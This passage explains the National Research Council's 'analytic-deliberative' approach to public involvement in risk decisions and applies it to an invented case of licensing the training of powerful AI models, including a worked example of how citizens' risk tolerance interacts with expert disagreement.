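The National Research Council, which advised the US government on science, set out the best-known middle position in its 1996 report *Understanding Risk*. Officials usually waited for experts to finish an assessment and then explained the result to the public. The council thought the public should be involved earlier, because experts might otherwise answer a question that nobody affected was asking. It recommended an "analytic-deliberative" process. Analysis means systematic methods that other specialists can check, and deliberation means discussion in which people exchange views, question one another and try to persuade. Scientists, officials and affected people first deliberate about what to analyse, then discuss the results, and go back for more analysis if they need it.

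The table applies this to an invented case in which a government is considering whether to require a licence for training the most powerful AI models.

| Stage | What experts do | What citizens do |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Explain which options are feasible | Say which harms, benefits and options matter to them |
| Estimating | Estimate the outcomes of each option and report their disagreements | Question the assumptions and ask for missing analysis |
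| Weighing | Correct factual mistakes | Say how much risk they would accept, and for what benefit |

The elected government then makes the decision and explains it. Suppose optimistic experts think licensing would cut the chance of a catastrophe over ten years from 2 to 1 per cent, while pessimistic experts think it would cut it from 10 to 5 per cent. Both groups agree it would delay new medicines by two years. The citizens decide they would accept the delay if licensing cut the risk by at least 2 percentage points. The government should then introduce licences if the pessimists are right, but not if the optimists are. The scientific dispute remains unsettled, but the citizens' decision shows that the choice depends on it, and roughly how accurate the answer needs to be.

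The process would also have improved Britain's debate on genetically modified crops, because the public could have discussed the scientific review. The Cambridge board came much closer to this process than the British debate did.

Kahan and Slovic's point about expert outlooks applies here too. If values influence experts' estimates, having experts supply the facts and citizens the values will not quite work. The council's process allows for some of this, because citizens question the assumptions and can ask to hear from experts who disagree, but it cannot create knowledge that nobody has. If experts' estimates for AI remain as far apart as they are now, the citizens' decision may depend on a question the experts can't answer. Citizens would then have to decide how to act without knowing the answer, and experts have no special authority over that choice.

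The process is also slow. A panel that spent a year on one AI model would probably report after the developer had replaced it. Citizens could more usefully decide in advance what level of risk should stop a release and who should have the power to stop it. Specialists could then apply those rules to each new model.
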